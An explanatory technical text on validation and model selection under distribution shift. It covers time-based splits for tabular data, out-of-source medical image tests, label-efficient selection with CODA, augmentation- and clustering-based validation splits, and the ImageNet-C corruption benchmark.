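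It is hard to say in general which pattern is more common. For tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet), *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt and by Nastl and Hardt, that found positive correlations between in-distribution and shifted performance. The paper's own experiments suggest that the pattern can change within a single task. The two kinds of performance mostly improved together when there was little training data, but moved in opposite directions on several tasks when there were millions of rows.

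### Validating on a later period

Many tabular datasets include dates, so developers can train on older records, validate on newer ones and test on the newest. Rubachev and colleagues did this for seven of their eight tasks. To predict flight delays, they trained on 2016–2022, validated on 2023 and tested on 2024. For bank fraud, they set aside the last four weeks, validating on the first two and testing on the last two. For the eighth task, Istella, which concerns the relevance of search results, they validated and tested on separate groups of search queries.

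For each task, the training sets started at 10,000 rows and doubled up to 5.12 million, with a final set of up to around ten million. Every larger set contained the smaller ones, and the validation and test data stayed the same. Random rows held out from the training period formed in-distribution validation and test sets of matching size.

The models included LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network. Each of these two had 100 tuning trials at every training size. With shifted validation, both improved with more training data on all eight tasks. The figures below are root mean squared errors, a measure of typical error (lower is better), except in the last two rows. Those rows give average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the rare positive cases above the rest (higher is better).

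| Task | Network, 10,000 rows | Network, largest set | LightGBM, 10,000 rows | LightGBM, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking Time | 0.490 | 0.476 | 0.489 | 0.477 |
| Delivery ETA | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| Maps Routing | 0.168 | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.159 |
| Weather | 1.665 | 1.443 | 1.621 | 1.413 |
| Jane Street | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| Istella | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.168 | 0.129 |
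| Flight Delay | 0.346 | 0.373 | 0.344 | 0.370 |
| Bank Fraud | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.087 |

The network's error fell by 13% on Weather but by less than 3% on Cooking Time, even though the largest Cooking Time set has about 900 times as many rows as the smallest. On that task, choosing slightly worse settings could cancel most of the benefit of nine million rows.

In these experiments the proxy shift is very close to the deployment shift. For flight delays, the validation data come from 2023, the year before the test year, and share most of what changed after 2022. For Cooking Time, the validation data cover 21–27 December 2023 and the test period starts on 28 December. In Istella, the validation and test queries both come from the official test data, whose distribution differs from that of the training data, so selecting a model on the validation queries is closer to oracle selection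 than to using a proxy. A developer whose model will stay in use for years should expect the method to help less than it did in these experiments.

Validating on a later period also takes the most recent records out of training. A model that will predict delays in 2024 would probably learn more from 2023 than from 2016, but the developers have used 2023 for validation. They could retrain on all the data after choosing the settings, but they would then have no later period for deciding when to stop training.

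### Why more training data makes the choice matter more

Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 small networks to find out how large a network should be. They used eleven widths, from about 10,000 to 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each width and training size, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which control how much each step changes the parameters and how strongly training keeps them small. They saved the results every 1,000 steps, so they could select from the same training runs using either in-distribution or shifted validation data.

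Larger networks did better on in-distribution data for almost every task, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On later data, more training data still helped, but larger networks gave little or no consistent gain, and about 100,000 parameters were enough for most tasks. The two kinds of validation therefore favour increasingly different models as the training set grows.

Rubachev and colleagues then tuned the network and LightGBM twice at every training size, changing only the validation data. Up to several hundred thousand rows, this choice usually made little difference to performance on later data. From around a million rows, models tuned with in-distribution validation kept improving on in-distribution data as the training set grew, but got worse on later data, most clearly for networks on Weather, Flight Delay and Cooking Time. With shifted validation, performance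 on later data generally improved or levelled off, though in-distribution performance was sometimes worse as a result.

A likely reason the harm appears only with large training sets is that both kinds of validation can detect ordinary overfitting. A large network that has overfitted 10,000 rows does badly on any other data, so either validation set will lead the developer to a smaller network or a shorter training run. With ten million rows, the network can learn fine regularities of the training period that also hold for held-out rows from that period. In-distribution validation correctly measures these as improvements for that period, but only later data can show which of them no longer hold.

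In-distribution validation hurt LightGBM less than the network. LightGBM mostly gained less from extra data or got slightly worse, while the network sometimes got clearly worse. Rubachev and colleagues don't establish why. They tested only these two kinds of model in this way, so their results don't show that tree models in general are safe to tune on in-distribution data.

A developer with 20,000 rows could use a random split and lose little, but one with five million rows needed validation data from a later period. This runs against a common intuition that validation matters most when data are scarce. Having more rows also makes it easier to hold out a later period from training.

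### Models that use validation data as examples

Developers pretrain tabular foundation models on many tables, often artificial ones. Users then supply labelled rows, called the context, along with the rows to predict. The model uses the context as examples without changing its parameters. Users usually don't tune the model, so they have no separate use for validation data. The common default is to add it to the context with the other labelled rows.

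More data from the old distribution can harm these models too. In the main experiments of Rubachev and colleagues, where the context contained only training rows, the medium version of Kumo reached an average precision of 0.363 on Flight Delay with 80,000 rows. With 640,000 rows it fell to 0.351, below the 0.358 it had reached with 10,000. On Jane Street, a financial forecasting task, TabICL v2's error fell from 0.810 to 0.808 and then rose to 0.812. Neither case involved an in-distribution validation set, so a poor choice of settings can't explain the decline. Other recent models did better. TabPFN v3.5's error on Weather fell at every step, from 1.583 to 1.421.

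To see whether validation data could prevent the decline, Rubachev and colleagues made the shift larger on three tasks by restricting the training rows. For Flight Delay, they kept only March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and still validated on 2023 and tested on 2024. For Weather, they kept the latest 10% of the training rows, which came from late spring, then validated on June and tested on July. For Cooking Time, they kept the earliest 25%. They gave TabPFN v3.5 between 5,000 and 40,000 validation rows as extra context, and used the same rows to choose a network's settings and stopping point.

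TabPFN improved greatly when it had few training rows, and the gain grew with the number of validation rows. But as the training set grew, its performance on later data started to fall on all three tasks. This may be because the old rows outnumbered the recent ones and nothing in the context marks the recent rows as the ones to follow. The network was more stable and sometimes improved with more training rows.

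Using 5,000 validation rows instead of 40,000 also made little difference to the network. If that holds more widely, developers could use a few thousand recent rows for selection and train on the rest. This fits the view that, under shift, the kind of validation data matters more than the amount. In these three experiments, though, the validation data were much more like the test data than like the training data, so a few thousand rows that resemble the test data less might not work as well.

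### When new hospitals reverse the ranking

Medical images give an example with far less data. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared models that outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions. Some were U-Nets, a standard design for this task, trained from scratch. The others were adapted versions of DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million ordinary images. Kutlusan and Li chose checkpoints and settings using only images from the training source, then tested the models on eight datasets from other sources.

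They scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. These are the scores for breast ultrasound:

| Model | Validation images | BrEaST (outside) | BUS-UCLM (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual U-Net | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
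| Adapted DINOv2 | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |

The models' ranking on the validation images is reversed on both outside datasets (rank correlation −1). A developer who chose the residual U-Net for its validation score would have a regret of 0.067 on one outside dataset and 0.107 on the other. The comparison includes only 54 validation images and three models, and the two U-Nets' validation scores are too close to separate them. Still, DINOv2 ranks last on validation and first by a wide margin on the outside datasets.

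For polyps, as for tables, the usefulness of in-distribution scores depended on the amount of training data. With 326 training images, the plain U-Net trailed DINOv2 by 0.034 on images from the training source and by 0.121 on outside images, so comparing them in distribution would have led to the right choice. With all 1,305 images, the U-Net led by 0.002 in distribution, effectively a tie, but still trailed by 0.041 on outside images, so a developer could no longer have identified the better model from in-distribution scores.

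Kutlusan and Li also varied how much of DINOv2 they adapted. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions whose rank sets their capacity. For breast images, rank 16 scored 0.040 higher than rank 4 on validation after 20 passes through the training data, and 0.030 higher on the outside dataset BrEaST. After 40 passes, the advantage was still 0.038 on validation but only 0.001 on BrEaST. A developer relying on in-distribution validation would therefore have chosen the larger adaptation for almost no gain on BrEaST. For polyps, however, going from rank 4 to rank 32 raised the score on the largest outside dataset by 0.055 after 40 passes, so smaller adaptations are not always better under shift.

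According to Kutlusan and Li, a recurring observation is that the best setting in distribution isn't the best one out of distribution. Many of the differences in such comparisons are small. When they repeated one training run with the same random seed, its out-of-distribution score changed by up to 0.013 and its validation score by 0.004, so they don't interpret differences below 0.013 between single runs. By that standard, if a developer's chosen setting scores 0.01 below the best one out of distribution, that doesn't show the chosen setting is worse.

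Duplicate images can distort both validation and outside testing. Kutlusan and Li removed 114 near-duplicates from the 647 images in the breast dataset used for training. A random split could have put one copy in the training data and another in the validation data, where a model could score well by having memorized the first. Some copies of the same image had different outlines. The outside datasets also overlapped. All 60 images in one widely used polyp test set appear in another, so good scores on both are weaker evidence than they seem. None of the copied files was identical byte for byte, so a simple file comparison would have missed them.

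### Spending a few labels on the choice

If no proxy can be trusted, developers can wait until the new data arrive, label a few examples and use them to choose a model. This requires no new training, but developers need to have kept several candidate models and to have someone who can label the examples correctly.

Using the deployment data without labels would save the work of labeling it. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* tests this on twelve tasks in which models adapt from one image style to another, such as from paintings to sketches. Ordinary validation on the original style had an average regret of 2.35 points. A method that gives more weight to validation images resembling the new style averaged 17.5 points and did worse on eleven of the twelve tasks. It uses the same idea as importance-weighted cross-validation, but good weights are evidently hard to estimate from real images.

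Treating the candidates' majority prediction as the correct label worked better on those tasks, with an average regret of 1.1 points. But on Camelyon17 it lost 11.3 points, compared with 4.3 for in-distribution validation. If most candidates make the same mistakes on images from a new hospital, the few that classify those images correctly appear to be wrong.

CODA, the method that the paper introduces, starts from the majority opinion and corrects it with labels. Labelling images at random is wasteful because most labels don't help to separate the candidates. If two models give different answers on 10% of the images, then about 90 of 100 random labels will fall on images where both are right or both are wrong. CODA works in four steps:

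1. It adds up the candidates' predictions for each unlabelled image and takes the most favoured class as a provisional answer. From these answers it makes a first estimate of how often each model confuses each class with every other.
2. It turns these estimates into a probability that each model is the best of the pool. If f_k is the probability density for the accuracy of model k, and F_l(x) is the probability that model l has an accuracy of at most x, then the probability that k is best is ∫ f_k(x) ∏ F_l(x) dx, where the product runs over all the other models.
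3. For each unlabelled image, it works out how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. It weights these reductions by how likely each label is and asks a person to label the image with the largest expected reduction.
4. It updates its estimates with the new label and returns to the second step.

Across 26 tasks with images and text, CODA found a model within one point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in more than half of cases, and with fewer than 100 labels in more than 80%. It had the lowest total regret over the first 100 labels on 18 of the tasks, compared with five other ways of choosing what to label. These are the regrets, in points, on the four WILDS datasets among them:

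| Dataset | In-distribution validation | 100 random labels | 100 labels chosen by CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 9.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| FMoW | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| CivilComments | not available | 0.7 | 2.8 |

On iWildCam and Camelyon17, most of the benefit came from having any deployment labels at all. Labeling 100 random deployment examples removed more than 85% of the regret on each dataset, and CODA improved on that only for iWildCam. On FMoW, where in-distribution validation was already good, choosing by 100 random deployment labels was worse than choosing by the in-distribution set, because 100 labels measure accuracy too roughly to separate 240 candidates. Having a small validation set from deployment is therefore not always a good reason to discard a large in-distribution one.

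CODA can also fail badly. On CoLA, where models judge whether English sentences are grammatical, the model CODA chose after 50 labels was only 0.4 points below the best, but the one it chose after 100 labels was 56 points below. CODA had switched to a model that gives the same answer for every sentence, because it wrongly estimated that the two classes were closer in size than they are. It had a related problem on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, most of which are not toxic.

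A developer could not use regret to detect this, because calculating regret requires labels for all the data. A sensible precaution would be to label a small random sample separately and not use it in CODA. Thirty labels would be too few to tell two good models apart, but they would very probably be enough to detect a model that is 56 points worse than another.

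## Making a shift out of the training data: augmentations and clusters

Developers whose data all come from one hospital, or are all photographs, have no second domain to hold out. They can still make a proxy shift by altering the held-out examples or by holding out examples that differ as much as possible from the rest.

### Altering the held-out images

*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) covers the case where developers train on one domain, such as photographs, and will deploy on others they haven't seen, such as sketches. The researchers altered the ordinary validation photographs with 76 augmentations (automatic image changes) from a public library. The library sorts these into ten groups: arithmetic, artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolutional, edges, geometric, segmentation and weather.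 Each photograph enters the augmented set ten times, each time with one random augmentation from a different group. Developers make the set once and score every candidate on it.

The method assumes that future images will keep the features people use to recognize objects, and that a long enough list of alterations will cover most other possible changes. The augmented set is ten times as large as the original, but its size doesn't explain its advantage, because when Efthymiadis and colleagues made only one altered copy of each photograph, the set still predicted test accuracy clearly better than the unaltered photographs did.

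Most of the candidates were variants of a recognition method proposed in the same paper. The method reduces an image to a black-and-white map of its edges, which keeps an object's shape and removes its texture. The variants train on images, edge maps or both, with or without the augmentations. Some also combine two predictions at test time, one from the image and one from its edge map.

### Keeping the two sets of alterations apart

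A model that has trained on blurred photographs will do well on blurred validation photographs, even if it can't cope with any other change. For candidates that train with augmentations, Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore train with half of the groups and validate with the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Once they have chosen the settings, they train the final model with all ten groups.

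Without this scheme on PACS, validation overestimated the accuracy of the candidates trained with the augmentations. The same seems to have happened with ACVC, an existing method that used some of these augmentations in training. Because the overestimate affects only some candidates, it can change their ranking.

As with leave-one-domain-out validation in DomainBed, this scheme never tests the final model on an unfamiliar shift, because that model has trained on every group of augmentations. The halves may also be less independent than they look. Many blurs are convolutional filters, for example, so training with one of these groups partly prepares a model for the other.

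### Why the gain depends on what developers tune

Efthymiadis and colleagues ran three selection experiments on seven combinations of dataset and network. In the largest, they chose among their variants and tuned the learning rate, which required more than 4,500 trained models. In the other two, they fixed the variant and tuned only the learning rate, or only a loss weight that sets how much the edge maps count in training. These are the average test accuracies, in percent:

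| What developers choose | Ordinary validation | Augmented validation | Oracle | Relative gain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 55.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 15.4% | 93% |
| Loss weight | 58.9 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 3.9% | 74% |
| Learning rate | 60.8 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 1.6% | 61% |

When used to choose a method, augmented validation reached more than 98% of the oracle's accuracy on average. That figure is not very informative alone, because ordinary validation already reached about 97% when developers tuned only the learning rate. The gap closed is more informative, and it also rises from the bottom row to the top.

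This is probably because a bad learning rate leaves a network poorly trained, so it makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs too. The weight on the edge maps has little effect on accuracy there, because texture is a useful clue in photographs and a model can do well without using shape. The same model does badly on sketches, which have almost no texture. The methods differ mainly in how they use shape and augmentations, and ordinary validation is worst at detecting those differences. With one network on PACS, seven variants tied for the best score on ordinary photographs.

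Near-perfect scores are also a problem outside image recognition. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compares 112 configurations of a model for sensor data. Among the 83 that scored above 0.95 on a random split, higher scores correlated with lower precision on new devices (rank correlation −0.56) and new people (−0.65).

The gains behind these averages varied widely between datasets. More than half of the total gain from tuning the loss weight came from a single network on PACS, where test accuracy rose by 8.5 points. In four of the other six cases, the gain was 0.6 points or less. When tuning the learning rate, augmented validation did worse than ordinary validation in two cases, by 0.1 and 0.2 points.

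### Whether the alterations resemble the test images

The hidden domains in PACS are art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The augmentations include artistic filters and edge detection, so the proxy shift partly matches the deployment shift. The match is even closer for a candidate method that trains on edge maps, which has an advantage on validation images that consist of edges and a similar advantage on sketches.

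Two of the datasets, NICO++ and Camelyon17, contain no drawings. On NICO++, Efthymiadis and colleagues trained on photographs from one setting, such as grass, and tested on the other five. With augmented validation, they picked the best of only three variants, which was 2.3 points more accurate than the one they picked with ordinary validation. On Camelyon17, they trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on two others. With ordinary validation, they picked plain training, which reached 78.7%. With augmented validation, they picked training that also used edge maps, which reached 93.6%, close to the oracle's 94.5%.

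The benefit therefore extends beyond drawings. But slides from different hospitals differ in colour and contrast, which are both augmentation groups. Almost all of the gain on Camelyon17 came from choosing a method other than plain training. With the method fixed, augmented validation gained half a point when used to tune the learning rate and nothing when used to tune the loss weight. Repeating the PACS experiment without the artistic and edge groups would show how much of its gain depends on their resemblance to the drawings.

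In *PEER pressure* (2025), other researchers used the augmented set to select models trained on the photographs in PACS. Compared with ordinary validation, it raised accuracy on the hidden domains from 43.5% to 49.0% for plain training and from 48.8% to 54.9% for training with random augmentations. For PEER, a method that averages successive versions of a network, accuracy rose only from 57.5% to 59.3%. Averaging makes accuracy on hidden domains fluctuate less during training, which probably leaves less to gain from choosing a good model. Varying one of PEER's settings a hundredfold changed test accuracy by just 0.7 points, so even a perfect validation set could not have helped much in choosing that setting.

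### Choosing the held-out examples by their difference

An augmentation has to leave the right answer unchanged, which is easy to check for a photograph of a dog but harder for a table of blood tests. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift* (Napoli and White, 2024) avoids this problem by leaving the examples as they are and choosing which to hold out.

Napoli and White start from distributionally robust optimization, which means choosing the model that does best in the worst case. Ideally, developers would look for the split of their data that gives the candidate models the highest validation error, but they would have to retrain the models for every split they tried. Napoli and White instead look for the split that makes the training and validation sets differ most, because a standard result limits how far validation error can exceed training error when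 the two sets are similar.

They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A network turns each example into a list of numbers, its features. A kernel, which is a measure of similarity between examples, determines a further transformation of these features. The MMD is the distance between the average transformed features of the training set T and those of the validation set V:

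MMD(T, V) = ‖μ_T − μ_V‖

With a linear kernel, the transformation leaves the features unchanged, so the MMD is the distance between the two distributions' average features. With the Gaussian kernel that they also tried, the MMD reflects differences in the distributions' spread and shape as well.

Finding the split with the largest MMD turns out to be a familiar clustering problem. The k-means method divides examples into k clusters so that the scatter, the sum of squared distances from each example to the average of its cluster, is as small as possible. Kernel k-means does the same with the transformed features. For n examples, of which n_T go into training and n_V into validation, Napoli and White derive

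MMD² = n / (n_T × n_V) × (total scatter − scatter within T and V).

The total scatter, which is the sum of squared distances to the overall average, is the same for every split. Developers also fix the sizes of the two sets in advance. The split with the least scatter within the sets therefore has the largest MMD, and finding it is kernel k-means with two clusters.

Suppose the only feature is brightness. Three pictures of cats have values of 1, 2 and 6, three pictures of dogs have values of 3, 4 and 8, and the developer holds out one cat and one dog. The total scatter is 34. Three of the nine possible splits are:

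| Held out | Validation average | Training average | MMD | Scatter within the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 31 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

Holding out the two brightest pictures gives the largest MMD of all nine. The formula gives the same result, since 6 / (4 × 2) × (34 − 7) = 20.25, which is 4.5 squared.

With thousands of examples, nobody can list every split. The algorithm therefore improves one step by step:

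1. Train the network on all the available data, compute the features and start from any split.
2. Calculate the squared distance of every example from the average of each cluster.
3. Reassign the examples so that the total of these distances is as small as possible, while the validation set receives the same fraction of every class. A linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, finds this assignment exactly. Either cluster could become the validation set, so solve the problem both ways and keep the smaller total.
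4. Recalculate the averages and return to the second step until the assignment stops changing.

In the example, suppose a developer starts by holding out 2 and 4, which average 3, while the rest average 4.5. If the cluster around 3 becomes the validation set, the best assignment holds out 1 and 3, for a total of 25. If the cluster around 4.5 becomes the validation set, the best assignment holds out 6 and 8, for a total of 20.5. The algorithm keeps the second assignment, and the next round changes nothing. The algorithm always stops because the total never rises and the number of splits is finite, but it may stop at a split that is better than its neighbours and not the best overall.

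Without the class quotas, the clusters might match the classes, with every cat in training and every dog in validation. The quotas also limit how different the two sets can be. In a test with artificial classes, the MMD between them fell from 0.221 with one class to 0.129 with 500. Napoli and White put the useful limit for those data at around 100 classes.

### What the clustered splits achieved

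Napoli and White trained 5,160 networks on six datasets. On Camelyon17, SVIRO (images of the rear seats of ten car models) and a set of humpback whale recordings, they trained with CORAL and kept the test domain completely hidden. On VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita, they used a method that also learns from unlabelled examples of the test domain, so the deployment shift was partly known. The last column below covers only the first three datasets. Mix-up, the remaining method in the comparison, takes a random split and blends pairs of validation examples.

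| Validation split | Average accuracy, % | Gap closed, all six | Gap closed, hidden test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Mix-up | 75.2 | 10% | 11% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 75.6 | 28% | 32% |
| Kernel clustering | 77.0 | 47% | 49% |
| Linear clustering | 77.7 | 55% | 41% |
| Oracle | 80.1 | 100% | 100% |

Both kinds of clustering beat the random split by more than chance would explain. Their lead over leave-one-domain-out validation is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. A difference can be statistically significant even when the intervals overlap, and linear clustering's lead is borderline, at about two standard errors. But that lead shrinks from 27 percentage points to 9 on the three datasets where the test domain was hidden.

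The averages also give equal weight to large and small gaps between the random split and the oracle. On SVIRO, the random split reached 98.1% and the oracle 99.1%, so closing half the gap adds half a point. On the whale recordings, the gap was nine points, and kernel clustering closed less than two of them.

Napoli and White deliberately picked combinations of dataset and training method with a large gap between the random split and the oracle. That was a sensible way to compare the methods, but it means developers shouldn't expect a gain of two or three points on an arbitrary task. Napoli and White recommend ordinary validation for developers who expect no shift at all.

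### What holding out a domain costs

Changing the split changes both the training data and the validation data, so a better result could come from either. To separate the two effects, Napoli and White kept each split's training set but chose the models with the oracle. Average accuracy was 80.1% for the random split, 80.4% for linear clustering and 80.2% for kernel clustering. The clustered splits therefore hadn't made training better or worse, and their advantage came from model selection.

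With leave-one-domain-out validation, the oracle reached only 76.9%, so even a perfect choice of model could not make up for the domain missing from training. Accuracy fell most on Terra Incognita, from 45.8% to 38.9%, where one of three known camera locations was missing. On SVIRO, where one of nine car models was missing, it fell by 0.1 points, although accuracy there was so high that little could change.

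These figures make leave-one-domain-out validation look better as a way of choosing models. The models it selected averaged 75.6%, only 1.3 points below the best available from the same training data. The gap was 2.7 points for linear clustering and 5.4 for the random split. The smaller gap may be partly because weaker training left the candidates closer together. Still, the held-out domain seems to have been a good guide for selection, but the loss of training data seems to have largely cancelled the benefit.

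Napoli and White suggest that this loss of training data may explain why leave-one-domain-out validation did badly in DomainBed. It can be only part of the explanation, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz retrained on all the known domains, so only the models used for scoring were trained on less data.

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) also retrained on all the known domains and still found no reliable gain. The rule took the 16 best of 64 configurations by training-domain validation, then chose the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out score after subtracting a penalty for uneven results across domains. Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and Office-Home, then tested it unchanged on Terra Incognita and SVIRO. Across the 14 hidden domains in those two test datasets, it did worse than training-domain validation on nine and better on five. With the two datasets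 weighted equally, the average gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0.

The rule lost 0.3 points on SVIRO and gained 0.4 on Terra Incognita, though both differences are small enough to be chance. If missing data in the scoring models were the main problem, the rule should have done better on SVIRO, because each of those models lacked one domain in nine there and one in three on Terra Incognita.

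Zaveri tested all 64 configurations on the hidden domains of the two development datasets. Choosing by the plain leave-one-domain-out average had a regret of 2.1 points, against 0.9 for training-domain validation. Leave-one-domain-out scores had a higher rank correlation with test accuracy than training-domain validation scores on Office-Home (0.98 against 0.94), but a lower one on VLCS (0.67 against 0.81).

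### Whether the largest shift points the right way

A clustered split is the worst case among the ways of dividing the existing data, but it may not resemble the worst case in deployment. In the brightness example, the algorithm holds out the brightest pictures, so the developer selects the candidate that handles bright pictures best, even if the model will be used at night.

If the validation data are shifted much further from the training data than the deployment data are, they can't resemble the deployment data, whichever direction the deployment shift takes. The MMD is a distance, so the distance from validation to deployment is at least the distance from training to validation minus the distance from training to deployment. For example, if the validation pictures lie 4.5 units from the training pictures and the deployment pictures lie only 1 unit away, then validation and deployment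 are at least 3.5 units apart.

Napoli and White measured these distances on some of the whale recordings. With two artificial classes, the clustered validation set was 0.129 from the test data on average, while a random validation set was 0.095 away. The uncertainties are large (0.048 and 0.064), so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that clustering brought the validation data closer to the test data. If clustering helps, it probably does so by exposing candidates that are sensitive to large changes in general.

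They also compared five kinds of split and found that a larger MMD tended to go with higher test accuracy on every dataset except PACS. But that is only five points per dataset, and the Camelyon17 results give little reason to prefer the largest shift. Linear clustering had an MMD of 0.108 and an accuracy of 87.2%, while kernel clustering had nearly double the MMD, 0.206, and an accuracy of 87.3%. When they also fixed each hospital's share of the validation set, kernel clustering still had an MMD of 0.183, but its accuracy was 85.6%, the same as leave-one-domain-out validation, which had an MMD of 0.014. Some shift in the validation data looks better than none, but there is little evidence that developers should make it as large as possible.

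One remedy is to validate on shifts in more than one direction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a procedure that arranges each group's examples along a line by similarity. Developers hold out the 20% at one end, then the 20% at the other, and choose the setting with the best minority-group accuracy across both. In the brightness example, they would validate on dark pictures as well as bright ones.

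Developers can also make the shift smaller. *GeNeX* (2026) does this by clustering the data and then swapping a random share of examples back between the two sets, while keeping the class proportions the same. This helps only if developers have some idea of how strong the deployment shift will be. If they know the probable cause of the shift, Napoli and White suggest clustering by related features, such as colour for tissue stains or the background for camera traps. If they know what the deployment inputs will look like, they can match the split to those inputs directly.

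### Validation images from generative models

An image generator can make changes that simple filters can't, such as moving a dog from a lawn to a snowy street. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, notes that researchers have explored synthetic data far less for validation than for training.

In *When Domain Generalization meets Generalized Category Discovery* (2025), the researchers generated nine artificial domains for each of three datasets. They trained on six and validated on the other three (summer weather, grey colouring and urban settings). Training and validation therefore use different themes, much as they use different augmentation groups in the two-fold scheme. But if the same generator makes all nine domains, a model can learn the generator's quirks in training and score higher in validation because of them.

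Such quirks can matter even when the images look realistic. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) reports that adding generated fog and rain to clear daytime training photographs did little to improve object detection in real fog and rain, and sometimes made it worse. For example, the density of the generated fog could vary in physically impossible ways. Although the experiment used these images for training, a developer who validates on them could likewise select a model that copes only with artificial fog.

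Generated images don't have to be perfect to rank models well. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment with photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. The researchers had a model describe each photograph and generated new images from the descriptions. A neural network could easily tell these from the real ones. Even so, across different classifier designs, error on generated images roughly indicated error on real ones. The classifiers had trained only on generated images, and the generated scenes imitated the real ones, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of scenes.

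The generator's training data can also distort tuning. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports this problem with generated training images and ordinary validation photographs. The generator had been trained to imitate the dataset that the validation photographs came from, so validation accuracy was too high and tuning led to too large a value for one augmentation setting. The paper recommends separate validation data. A developer with only one dataset would need to set the validation photographs aside before training either the generator or the classifier.

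## Image corruptions: tuning on some kinds, testing on others

Researchers who study image corruptions also tune on a few kinds of corruption and test on others. How well this simulates an unknown shift depends on how similar the two groups are.

### Fifteen corruptions for testing and four for tuning

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became a standard benchmark for this purpose. It contains the ImageNet validation images with 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the dataset. A corruption is an automatic change that degrades an image but leaves its subject recognizable. Most of them imitate a real cause, such as low light (Gaussian noise), a moving camera (motion blur) or ice on the lens (frost).

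Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, and they also warn against fitting a model to them in other ways, because that would make it look more robust than it is. They supply four further corruptions for validation, one for each family:

| Family | Test corruptions | Validation corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
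| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To make them comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For corruption c, the corruption error is

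CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + E_3,c + E_4,c + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + A_2,c + A_3,c + A_4,c + A_5,c),

where E_s,c is the model's error rate at severity s and A_s,c is AlexNet's. If a model's five error rates add up to 250% and AlexNet's add up to 400%, the corruption error is 62.5%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 test corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

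Among seven networks ranging from AlexNet to ResNet-50, ranking by error on clean images gave nearly the same order as ranking by mCE, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Clean-image error was a less reliable guide among networks with similar accuracy. ResNet-50 had a clean-image error of 23.9%, slightly better than MSDNet and a Multigrid network (both 24.6%) and DenseNet-121 (25.6%). But its mCE was 76.7, while the other three scored between 73.3 and 73.6. A developer choosing among these four by in-distribution validation would have picked ResNet-50, the least robust to corruption.

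### How closely the validation corruptions resemble the test corruptions

Speckle noise and shot noise both tend to be stronger in brighter parts of an image. Gaussian blur and defocus both mix each pixel with its neighbours. Spatter covers parts of the view, as snow and frost do. Saturation is a less obvious match. It changes the colours of the whole image, somewhat as brightness and contrast do, but has little in common with pixelation or elastic distortion.

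Testing on new kinds of corruption matters because robustness to one family of corruptions often does not carry over to another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on images with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at three strengths each. The models trained on blur became more accurate on new blurred images but gained almost nothing on noisy ones, and the reverse held for the models trained on noise. Neither kind of training reduced accuracy on the other family.

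Training on one corruption may not make a model robust to others, even in the same family. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study in which training on one type of blur did not carry over well to other blurs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* similarly reports that ResNet-50 models trained on some of the ImageNet-C corruptions became robust only to those corruptions, with a few exceptions.

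These results are about training on a corruption. Tuning on one has a weaker effect, because it only chooses among models that have mostly never trained on it. But if noise and blur favour different settings, a developer who tunes only on noise may choose badly for blur. The four validation corruptions avoid this problem because they include one from every family in the test. A developer facing an unknown shift can't ensure that every family is covered, so success on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of how much damage a fifth family would do.

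### A test set chosen to look different

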